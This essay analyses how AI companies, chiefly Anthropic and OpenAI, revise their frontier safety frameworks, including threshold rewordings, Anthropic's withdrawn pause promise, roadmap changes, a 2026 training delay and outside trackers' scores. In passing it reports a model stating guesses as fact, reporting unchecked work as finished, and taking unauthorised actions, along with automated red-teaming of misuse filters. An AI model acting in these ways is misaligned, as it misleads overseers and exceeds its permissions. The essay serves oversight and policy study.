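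In a similar survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. For the previous model, such numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the answers with the respondents. Anthropic suspected that the same would happen with Mythos Preview, but it did not hold those discussions.

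The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives more concrete evidence. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of the model. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, but concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The benchmark trend also supported Anthropic's case. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, so the earlier jump had not become a continuing acceleration.

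Anthropic was less confident in its next risk report, in August. AI had significantly sped up the company's research, though Anthropic did not believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also had a more powerful model that it did not plan to release. This "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still rated that model well below its human researchers and engineers, and Anthropic kept its risk estimate at low.

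Claude's research judgement, which Anthropic had described as lagging behind its engineering, is also improving. In an internal experiment, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

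Claude also writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to Benzinga, which cited the August risk report. Neither part of the threshold depends on this share, so Claude could write all of this code without meeting the July definition if it could not replace the whole staff and progress continued at its old pace.

### The novel weapons threshold

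Anthropic said it made the May edit to better track the threat of concern, but its explanation didn't identify the threat or include any evidence. A company could give the same reason for almost any revision.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is in the Mythos Preview system card, published the month before. The company conceded that "under a very literal reading" the model and many others already met the old wording, because they make almost anyone more productive, including people who want to build weapons. It said it had meant something much larger, such as the effect of constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. The policy already had a lower threshold for help with known weapons, and the higher one would be pointless if every model that met the lower one also met it.

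This is a much better reason than the one in the change log because it identifies the danger and a real defect in the wording. Anthropic was also already testing models against the standard it later wrote into the policy. It had asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of them as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the threshold, but nobody gave a 4. The company also pointed out that its standard resembled the wording of an earlier version of the policy, which suggests that the broad February text was the exception.

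The edit made one condition of the threshold harder to meet and another easier. A model now has to stand in for a scarce specialist across the whole process, from design to deployment, whereas "significant help" used to be enough. However, the weapons no longer have to be far more damaging than COVID-19, only comparable or worse. These opposite changes are some evidence that Anthropic would follow its reasoning in either direction.

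The new wording is weaker on coverage. The old text gave expert-backed teams as its example of the people a model might help. Suppose such a team has a 5% chance of success, and a model raises this to 15% by speeding up the team's work and catching its mistakes. The danger from that team has tripled, even though the model hasn't replaced anyone. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

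This objection became practical with Mythos 5. In June Anthropic judged that the model was near the new threshold but had not crossed it, and called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is significant help by any ordinary reading, so Mythos 5 very probably met the February wording but not the May one, unless the old requirement for damage far beyond COVID-19 would have excluded it. Of the 2026 rewordings, this one most clearly changed a released model's status.

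Even under the new wording, the evidence was mixed. In one exercise, six two-person teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to settle much, since generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if the two groups were equally good. But the new threshold is about replacing specialist knowledge, and the result suggests that specialists had no large advantage once everyone had the model.

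Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model was poor at open-ended ideas, rarely challenged a flawed plan and was too optimistic about what would work. The company also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before the launch.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but it still added much of the protection that crossing it would have required. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that pass advanced biology requests to a less capable model, and gave only vetted users access to the full biological abilities. A company that wanted the May edit mainly to avoid safeguards would be very unlikely to have added these protections.

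For models at this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry secure the weights to roughly the fourth security level defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state that tried hard might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this, and it was still developing its defences. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would not have been obliged to follow its own recommendation, but it would have had to address in its next risk report whether it was meeting that standard.

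### Whether frequent corrections show good faith

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that it could have avoided this scrutiny by keeping the February wording and interpreting it narrowly for each new model, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Instead, Anthropic admitted that Mythos Preview met a literal reading of that wording, announced that it would probably change the text, and then published the new version and a marked-up copy, which let readers compare the two.

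Anthropic's willingness to disclose unflattering facts supports this view. Its August risk report revealed a gap in its safety filters that the company had missed for eleven months, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company has also accepted correction from outsiders. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then published a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

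Mowshowitz's mixed view fits the evidence well. He was at first sceptical of the risk reports but now credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it could have withheld. He finds the new research definition harder to follow than the old one, but acceptable. He also accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because a rule that nobody can ever loosen has to be lax from the start.

He objects to how easily the company makes these changes. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to alter the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but still below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far about what to release. But a threshold that works this way adds little to the developer's judgement at the time,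 and developers set thresholds in advance to avoid relying on that judgement. He wants it to be much harder to change a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and he wants developers to make real sacrifices to follow a rule even when they have come to think it is foolish.

Frequent corrections are therefore better evidence of openness than of restraint. They would also be evidence of restraint if they sometimes brought a current model over the threshold. Anthropic lowered the level of damage in the weapons threshold, but no model is known to have crossed it as a result. The company could make its corrections easier to judge by listing the models whose status each one changes. In its assessment of Mythos 5, for example, it could also have given the verdict under the February wording, which it had replaced only weeks earlier.

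## When a revision removes the promise to stop

Alder could keep its threshold at 20 networks, go on requiring the filter, and still launch in July if it changed the rule for what happens when the filter isn't ready. Suppose its old framework barred the release of any model that broke into 20 or more networks until the filter was ready, and its new one lets Alder release the model and publish a report about the missing filter. The model that broke into 24 networks still counts as dangerous, but Alder no longer has to wait for the filter before releasing it.

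Such a revision clearly loosens the framework, because it allows a release that the old version forbade. It is harder to decide whether the company was entitled to make it, especially if the framework always included a right to revise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened their promises to hold back a dangerous model, citing rivals' behaviour. OpenAI added a narrow exception in April 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its promise ten months later.

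### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

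A strict filter can prevent harm even when a rival's is weaker, so the argument that criminals can get the same help elsewhere holds less often than it seems to. Suppose a rival's filter stops 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 99%. If the two filters fail independently, an attacker who tries each model once gets help about 41% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.99). If OpenAI lets its filter slip to 80%, the attacker gets help 52% of the time. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but it would have raised the overall risk, so it could not use the exception. These figures are invented, but they show that the condition about overall risk could prevent real harm if OpenAI applied it strictly.

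OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met each condition, though the duty to share information gives outsiders something to check. The exception also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the weakest company.

A rival's carelessness could also lower OpenAI's standard without OpenAI invoking the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that rivals' models already pose. OpenAI does not commit to announcing anything at this step.

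It is unclear whether OpenAI has used the exception. The company would have to acknowledge using it, so readers can check for a statement in the system card of each new model at High or Critical. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on its own reading of a rule, not on a rival's actions, so it was not using the exception.

### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for a model. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

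Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, doesn't contain that commitment. Its table lists two sets of safeguards for each danger threshold. Anthropic plans to follow the first set whatever its rivals do. It thinks every developer should follow the second set, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ most at the threshold for automated research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither users backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Its own plans at that threshold are ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and published reports on all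 of these. Anthropic could carry out all of these plans and still be unable to make that argument.

Two new kinds of document accompany the table. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Risk reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total risk given rivals' models.

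An appendix still includes a duty to delay, but whether it applies depends on competitors. The next table compares this duty with the old rule for a model that needs safeguards Anthropic does not yet have.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
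| Anthropic has strong evidence that every close rival can make such an argument | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches those rivals |
| Rivals are close, and nobody can tell how safe their models are | Stop until the safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
| A rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangering the world | May lower its safeguards, if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate | No duty to delay |

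The third situation is the most common in practice, because companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to stop unless it had evidence against a rival. Now it may continue unless it has evidence that it is far ahead or that all its close rivals are safe. A single secretive competitor is enough to remove the duty to stop in the second situation.

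The duty to delay covers only "highly capable" models, those at the threshold for automated research, so none of the situations in the table would require Anthropic to delay a model because it could help with biological weapons. Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for such models. A delay based on Anthropic's lead also ends when Anthropic loses that lead. If the next company is three months behind, the delay lasts three months at most, even if Anthropic needs two years to make the model safe.

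Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any rival that greatly improves a safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, though it says it would not necessarily delay anything to do so.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. In 2023, before joining Anthropic, he had worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and that it always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR's first article on the idea also included an escape clause, which let a developer continue if it had exhausted other ways of stopping reckless rivals and told its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

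A general right to revise doesn't settle whether a change is justified. Alder's framework might state that Alder may change it at any time. If that statement excused every change, Alder could never break a promise in the framework, and nobody would learn anything from reading those promises. Readers can expect from the statement that the text may change as Alder learns more, but it gives them no reason to expect Alder to drop a promise because keeping it has become expensive.

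A specific reservation is a better defence than a general right to revise, but only in the situation it describes. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed a threshold, or was about to, and seriously endangered the world. Version 3.0 describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones move ahead, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". So Anthropic used its general right to revise, not this reservation, to remove the commitment that the reservation had qualified.

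What the company's staff told people also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this makes it harder for AI companies to trust each other and for governments to trust them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic researchers sometimes replied sharply to people who publicly doubted that the policy would ever force a pause. Mowshowitz also sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood Anthropic to say that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

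Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company is responsible for that impression. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable.

The fairest description is that Anthropic withdrew a promise before it came due. Anthropic is not known to have lacked any safeguard that the old policy required for its models in February 2026. Withdrawing a promise early does less damage than breaking it when it comes due, because others have time to adjust. But someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the promise, or who argued against stricter laws because companies had already bound themselves, cannot undo that decision. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think Anthropic can owe something for this even if it was right to change the policy.

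### Is the new policy better?

Karnofsky mainly argues that the old policy had begun to produce the wrong kind of work. He credits it with a partial success, because to meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and he doubts they would have without a shared public goal. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

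He thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led the company to hire more security staff, but also to concentrate on a few measures to protect model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that this focus led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements. Employees disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights.

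He expected the higher levels to be worse. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that this would happen within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. RAND had described the top level of security, against the most capable states, as "currently not possible" for a company by itself. The staff preparing for ASL-4 could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time.

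A pause of several years might be worthwhile if other developers joined it, but Karnofsky did not believe they would. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the change similarly, arguing that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on. In the policy, Anthropic adds that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

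Karnofsky also felt that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. The more a company stands to lose when a model reaches a threshold, the more its staff will want to conclude that the model hasn't reached it. It is easier for them to be frank if the only consequence is a report. The record since February partly supports this argument. Anthropic readily accepts that its recent models have reached the threshold for sabotage in high-stakes settings. But it has made its threshold for automated research harder to meet, and it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be just short of the one for novel weapons, so the temptation remains despite the lighter consequences.

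Chris Painter of METR worried about losing a clear tripwire. Under the old policy, when a model crossed a threshold, the company had to stop or show that its safeguards were ready, and outsiders could ask which it had done. Under the new one, the danger can rise a little with each model, and be reported each time, without ever reaching a point where anyone has to act. Anthropic would reply that the old tripwire did not work well either, because the company could rarely tell whether a model had crossed it. But the old rule did work in a doubtful case in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections without anyone having to prove that the risk was high.

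Mowshowitz expects competition to become an excuse for almost anything. The old exception applied only if a rival had gone first, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to reach a threshold without the recommended safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautiously sides with Anthropic, concluding that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI also fears that other developers will cite the change to justify weakening their own commitments without adding anything like risk reports or roadmaps. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, so their reaction could matter more than Anthropic's conduct.

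Karnofsky argues persuasively that Anthropic could not have kept the old promise at the higher levels without a pause that might have lasted years. His case for removing the promise everywhere is weaker. Anthropic could have kept it for safeguards that a single company can build, as it had with ASL-3, and dropped it only for security that needs a government's help. It could also have limited the length of any pause, for example by promising to delay a model for up to three months if the recommended safeguards were not ready. Either version would still have required Anthropic to pause in some cases, without committing it to a pause that lasted years.

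### Was the change made honestly?

Anthropic announced the change before any model had triggered the promise to stop, so critics could object in advance. Mowshowitz thanked the company for this, while also accusing it of breaking its word. Karnofsky took personal responsibility for the change and explained what he had disliked about the old policy, including effects that outsiders could not have seen.

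Anthropic's official announcement is less direct about the removal of the promise to stop. It lists three key elements of the new version: the separation of company plans from industry recommendations, the roadmap, and the risk reports with outside review. No sentence plainly states that the promise was removed, so a reader has to infer it from phrases such as "more realistic unilateral commitments". The introduction to the policy is clearer. Anthropic writes there that its previous version committed it to acceptable levels of risk whatever other developers did, and that this has changed. As with OpenAI's revision in 2025, someone who read only the announcement would learn more about what the company added than about what it removed.

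Karnofsky openly says that he is correcting design flaws, and the main flaw he identifies is that the policy would have made Anthropic stop. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he wasn't reacting to one bad test result. But the company rewrote the policy, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels", and its leaders thought it could reach them within two years. If two years counts as "soon", this fits the definition of goalpost shifting.

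The revision could still be right, because the definition concerns why a developer changed a rule, and a developer can have a good reason to avoid a consequence. Anthropic stated its reason openly, so readers can argue with it directly, which they can't do when a company loosens a rule and calls the change a clarification.

### The roadmap and its record

A missing safeguard used to delay a model, but now it may mean only a missed goal on the roadmap, so it matters whether Anthropic takes those goals seriously. Anthropic's rule for itself is to strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it could not achieve them. It logs each change on the roadmap's page and gives a reason. These are the main entries up to 19 October 2026.

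| Date | Goal | What Anthropic did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Start "moonshot" security projects, and report internally on data retention | Met both | – |
| 5 May | Any further goal on data retention | Set none | A project was under way, and a deadline would not help it |
| 5 May | First phase of the moonshots | Moved the date from 15 May to 30 September | It gave priority to broader security improvements |
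| 8 July | Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Counted its published policy framework as meeting the goal | – |
| 10 July | Keep the public version of Claude's constitution up to date | Started the 90-day limit later | It was clarifying the wording |
| 19 October | First phase of the moonshots | Judged it broadly achieved | It left out matching physical security in favour of other work |
| 19 October | Build internal attacks on its safeguards that outdo outside testers | Met it more than two months early | – |
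| 19 October | Measures to uphold Claude's constitution | Retired the goal | It wanted to reconsider which alignment goals work best |

The best result came from testing safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its filters for biological weapons, and it set out to build an automated system that would do better. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking a day or two where people had needed weeks or months. Anthropic had defined success in advance as outperforming the testers, so this goal is easier to judge than most of the others.

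The moonshot delay is harder to assess. Anthropic moved the deadline ten days before it fell due, so the timing counts against the change. But its explanation is plausible. Karnofsky had complained in February that the company was neglecting basic security, and in May the company moved people to that work. It had also begun to doubt that isolated computer networks, one of the ideas in the project, were feasible within a year or two. In October it reported a working prototype of a highly secure research environment and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. However, it had spent little effort on the physical security that such an environment would need, so "broadly achieved" is a favourable description.

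Anthropic mislabeled the July edit, which loosened a commitment. The company used to promise to publish updates to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, within 90 days of changing the text internally. Now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the constitution on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the old deadline would have been 1 April and the new one would be 30 August. There may be a good argument for this change, since a draft that no deployed model has learned from affects few people, but Anthropic did not give it.

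The retired goal matters most. Anthropic had carried out much of it, including regular checks of each model's behaviour against the constitution, but had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had tried checking samples of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing so routinely. That is a sensible reason to drop those checks, but Anthropic dropped the whole goal without replacing it. By 19 October, the roadmap had dated goals for security, misuse and policy but none specifically for alignment, even though Anthropic lists alignment as one of its four priority areas. Only the plan to keep the public constitution current remains.

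None of this clearly violates the rule. Anthropic never wrote that it was lowering a goal because it couldn't meet it, and it added new goals for the security of its data centres and for policy. However, the word "simply" makes the rule almost impossible to break. A company that falls behind on a project has nearly always prioritised something else, so it can nearly always describe the failure as a choice. A stricter rule would require the company to leave the original goal and date on the page, marked as missed, whatever the reason.

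Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of the goals in its roadmap by then, but the target for its main security goal is 1 July 2027. Even by that date, it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and it keeps some details of the roadmap private. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to hold back models that were ready before the safeguards, but the roadmap has no such requirement.

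### The training delay of November 2026

Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would now keep going in almost any circumstances. In April 2026 he promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic has since slowed down at least twice.

The first pause came in the summer, when Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the decision did not follow any particular incident and came less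 than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says pretraining has moved from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic can improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

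Anthropic has made other sacrifices. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes how Anthropic held back some new models from public release because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them. It also limited internal use of another model while it improved its monitoring. The company moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and plans to move more than 100 others. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

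The old promise would have required Anthropic to hold back a model until the filters were ready. Anthropic did so without the promise, which is evidence against the view that only a binding rule could restrain it. In version 3.1 of its policy, issued in April, the company had already made explicit that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it.

The November delay is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic hasn't published the standard that the next model's alignment and security must meet, so in January outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model met it or the company just decided to stop waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a sham delay would be so flagrant after such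 a public statement that an employee would expose it. That is some reassurance, but Anthropic's formal complaints channel covers breaches of its policy, and the policy doesn't require this delay.

Six weeks is also much shorter than the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old promise might cause. A company that accepts a short delay on terms it chose may still refuse a long one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't. Some of the reactions that InfoQ collected are much harsher. Several people called the announcement safety theatre, and David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would burden smaller competitors.

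Amodei's proposals for new laws fit the reasoning behind version 3.0 fairly well. He wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own. A reader who accepts that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by holding back alone will find the difference reasonable.

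But the delay also undermines part of the case for version 3.0. In February, Karnofsky argued that it was not good for responsible developers to slow down when others would not. By November, Anthropic was doing so, at least for six weeks, and evidently found the delay acceptable. It could therefore have promised a delay of that length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, and that it "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He attaches no threshold or test to that last statement.

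Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have access to the company much as employees do. They could check whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November. If Anthropic writes down the standard it is aiming for, they could also check whether the model met it before training began.

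## How AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and others have judged revisions

Few people have time to compare two versions of a safety framework line by line, so most learn about revisions from trackers, the outside people and groups who follow and grade the frameworks. One tracker spotted the ambiguity behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute about ten months before OpenAI mentioned it. But trackers disagree about what makes a revision bad, and judging revisions is a sideline for most of them.

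### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". Its scorecard gives seven companies a percentage in each of seven categories, such as testing for dangerous abilities, security and safety research. For sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

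None of the seven categories covers how a company revises its thresholds. Stein-Perlman judged revisions in two blog posts, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which compare each company's new text with its old one.

| Change | His verdict | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | Weaker, but fine for now | It would worry him once models were closer to being dangerous |
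| Anthropic: a wider exception for reckless rivals | Fine in principle | He wanted a much blunter admission of the risk |
| Anthropic: non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards | Better | A company that won't promise specifics should still share its plans |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards against misaligned models in internal use | Much better, but inadequate | The old version had one sentence on alignment, and the new one doesn't specify how much evidence is enough |
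| OpenAI: new wording for the High thresholds | Unclear | In biology, it could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them |
| OpenAI: no more promise of outside audits of its test results | "Weaker but more honest" | OpenAI had ignored the promise |
| OpenAI: persuasion removed | Seems right | Deception worried him more than the power to change people's views |
| OpenAI: an exception for careless rivals | Good | OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and to share evidence of it |

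Stein-Perlman doesn't treat every loosening as a mistake. For example, he accepted a change to Anthropic's exception for rivals. In 2023, Anthropic limited the exception to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and promised to act only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the exception required only a careless rival that seriously endangered the world. Stein-Perlman quoted both texts and still thought the idea was fine, but he wanted Anthropic to promise to sound the alarm if it ever used the exception, for instance by estimating how many casualties a year it expected to cause.

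Stein-Perlman is stricter about vaguely worded promises. Anthropic had written that it would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since its last full assessment. An Anthropic employee replied that this was the six-month limit he was asking for. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if Anthropic checked every two months, it could check at 5.5 months, when no assessment was due, and not check again until 7.5 months. He didn't expect Anthropic to exploit the gap, but such wording made it harder for him to compare different companies' promises.

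His most valuable observation is in a footnote to the OpenAI post. He thought OpenAI would probably require safeguards against a misaligned model once the model was rated High in cybersecurity, but he found the text unclear and said the model might also need to have long-range autonomy. He also noticed that OpenAI promised to publish test results only for the dangers it fully tracked, which did not include long-range autonomy. Readers might therefore never see the results that determined whether safeguards were required.

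When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it had "recently realized" that this ambiguity existed. The footnote supports OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous, which one of its critics had denied. But it also makes the timing look worse, because an outsider had publicly described the problem when the framework was new. OpenAI had ten months to find and fix the ambiguity, whether or not anyone there read the post.

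### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI is a nonprofit based in France, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these groups, for an overall score of 34%, the highest of any company. The median company scored 18%.

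One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company or reader can dispute individual scores.

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which borrows heavily from aviation and nuclear power. Under the framework, each developer should first set a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer should then set two measurable thresholds, one for the danger (such as a test score) and one for the safeguards. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet theirs, and development stops until they do.

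Suppose Alder accepts at most a 1% chance per year that a gang using its model will black out a city. Experts estimate that a model that can break into 20 practice networks would raise the chance to 4% if it had no filter. The filter must therefore stop at least three-quarters of such attacks. If Alder later raises its pass mark to 30 networks, it has to explain how a model that breaks into 29 could run without a filter and still keep the yearly chance at or below 1%. It might answer that the experts overestimated the danger because they didn't know about the ten flawed networks, which outsiders could check.

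SaferAI's main argument for numbers is that companies that never state a risk tolerance still set one through the safeguards they choose, but most outsiders can't tell what it is or notice when it rises. However, Alder's 4% would be an educated guess, whereas aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents. Campos and colleagues suggest getting such figures from structured surveys of experts, backed by measurements. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the methods AI companies would need for risk analysis may not exist yet. Even a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 28% for risk analysis, against 75% for governance.

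#### What the scores reveal about revisions

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, so the researchers could compare the versions. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August it had dropped the first commitment and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

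In its September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind replaced a figure for accelerated AI research, twice the 2020 to 2024 pace, with a reference to "historical rates". It also stopped naming three internal councils involved in governance and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function", so the framework became less open about who makes its decisions.

Stelling and colleagues object that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. They don't conclude that either company became less careful, since a company can improve its practices while simplifying its public text. In February 2026, while they were still working on the paper, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They cited the company's long public explanation as evidence that openness is feasible, but did not assess whether the explanation was right.

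All seven changes they list for xAI and Google DeepMind are weakenings. But they also credit Google DeepMind as the only company to cover all four kinds of danger they look for, including harmful manipulation, which it added in the same revision. Someone who read only the list would miss that addition and think the revision was entirely harmful.

The overall scores are also a poor guide to these revisions. Between SaferAI's July 2025 ratings and the paper, xAI fell from 18% to 16% and Google DeepMind stayed at 20%. But Anthropic and Meta each lost a point without changing their frameworks, so rescoring alone could account for half of xAI's fall. The paper also gives OpenAI 35% for governance in one place and 39% in another. The individual criteria, with their quotations, are much more informative.

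Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the method. They check whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. If Alder raised its pass mark from 20 networks to 30 the month before a launch, its score would probably not change.

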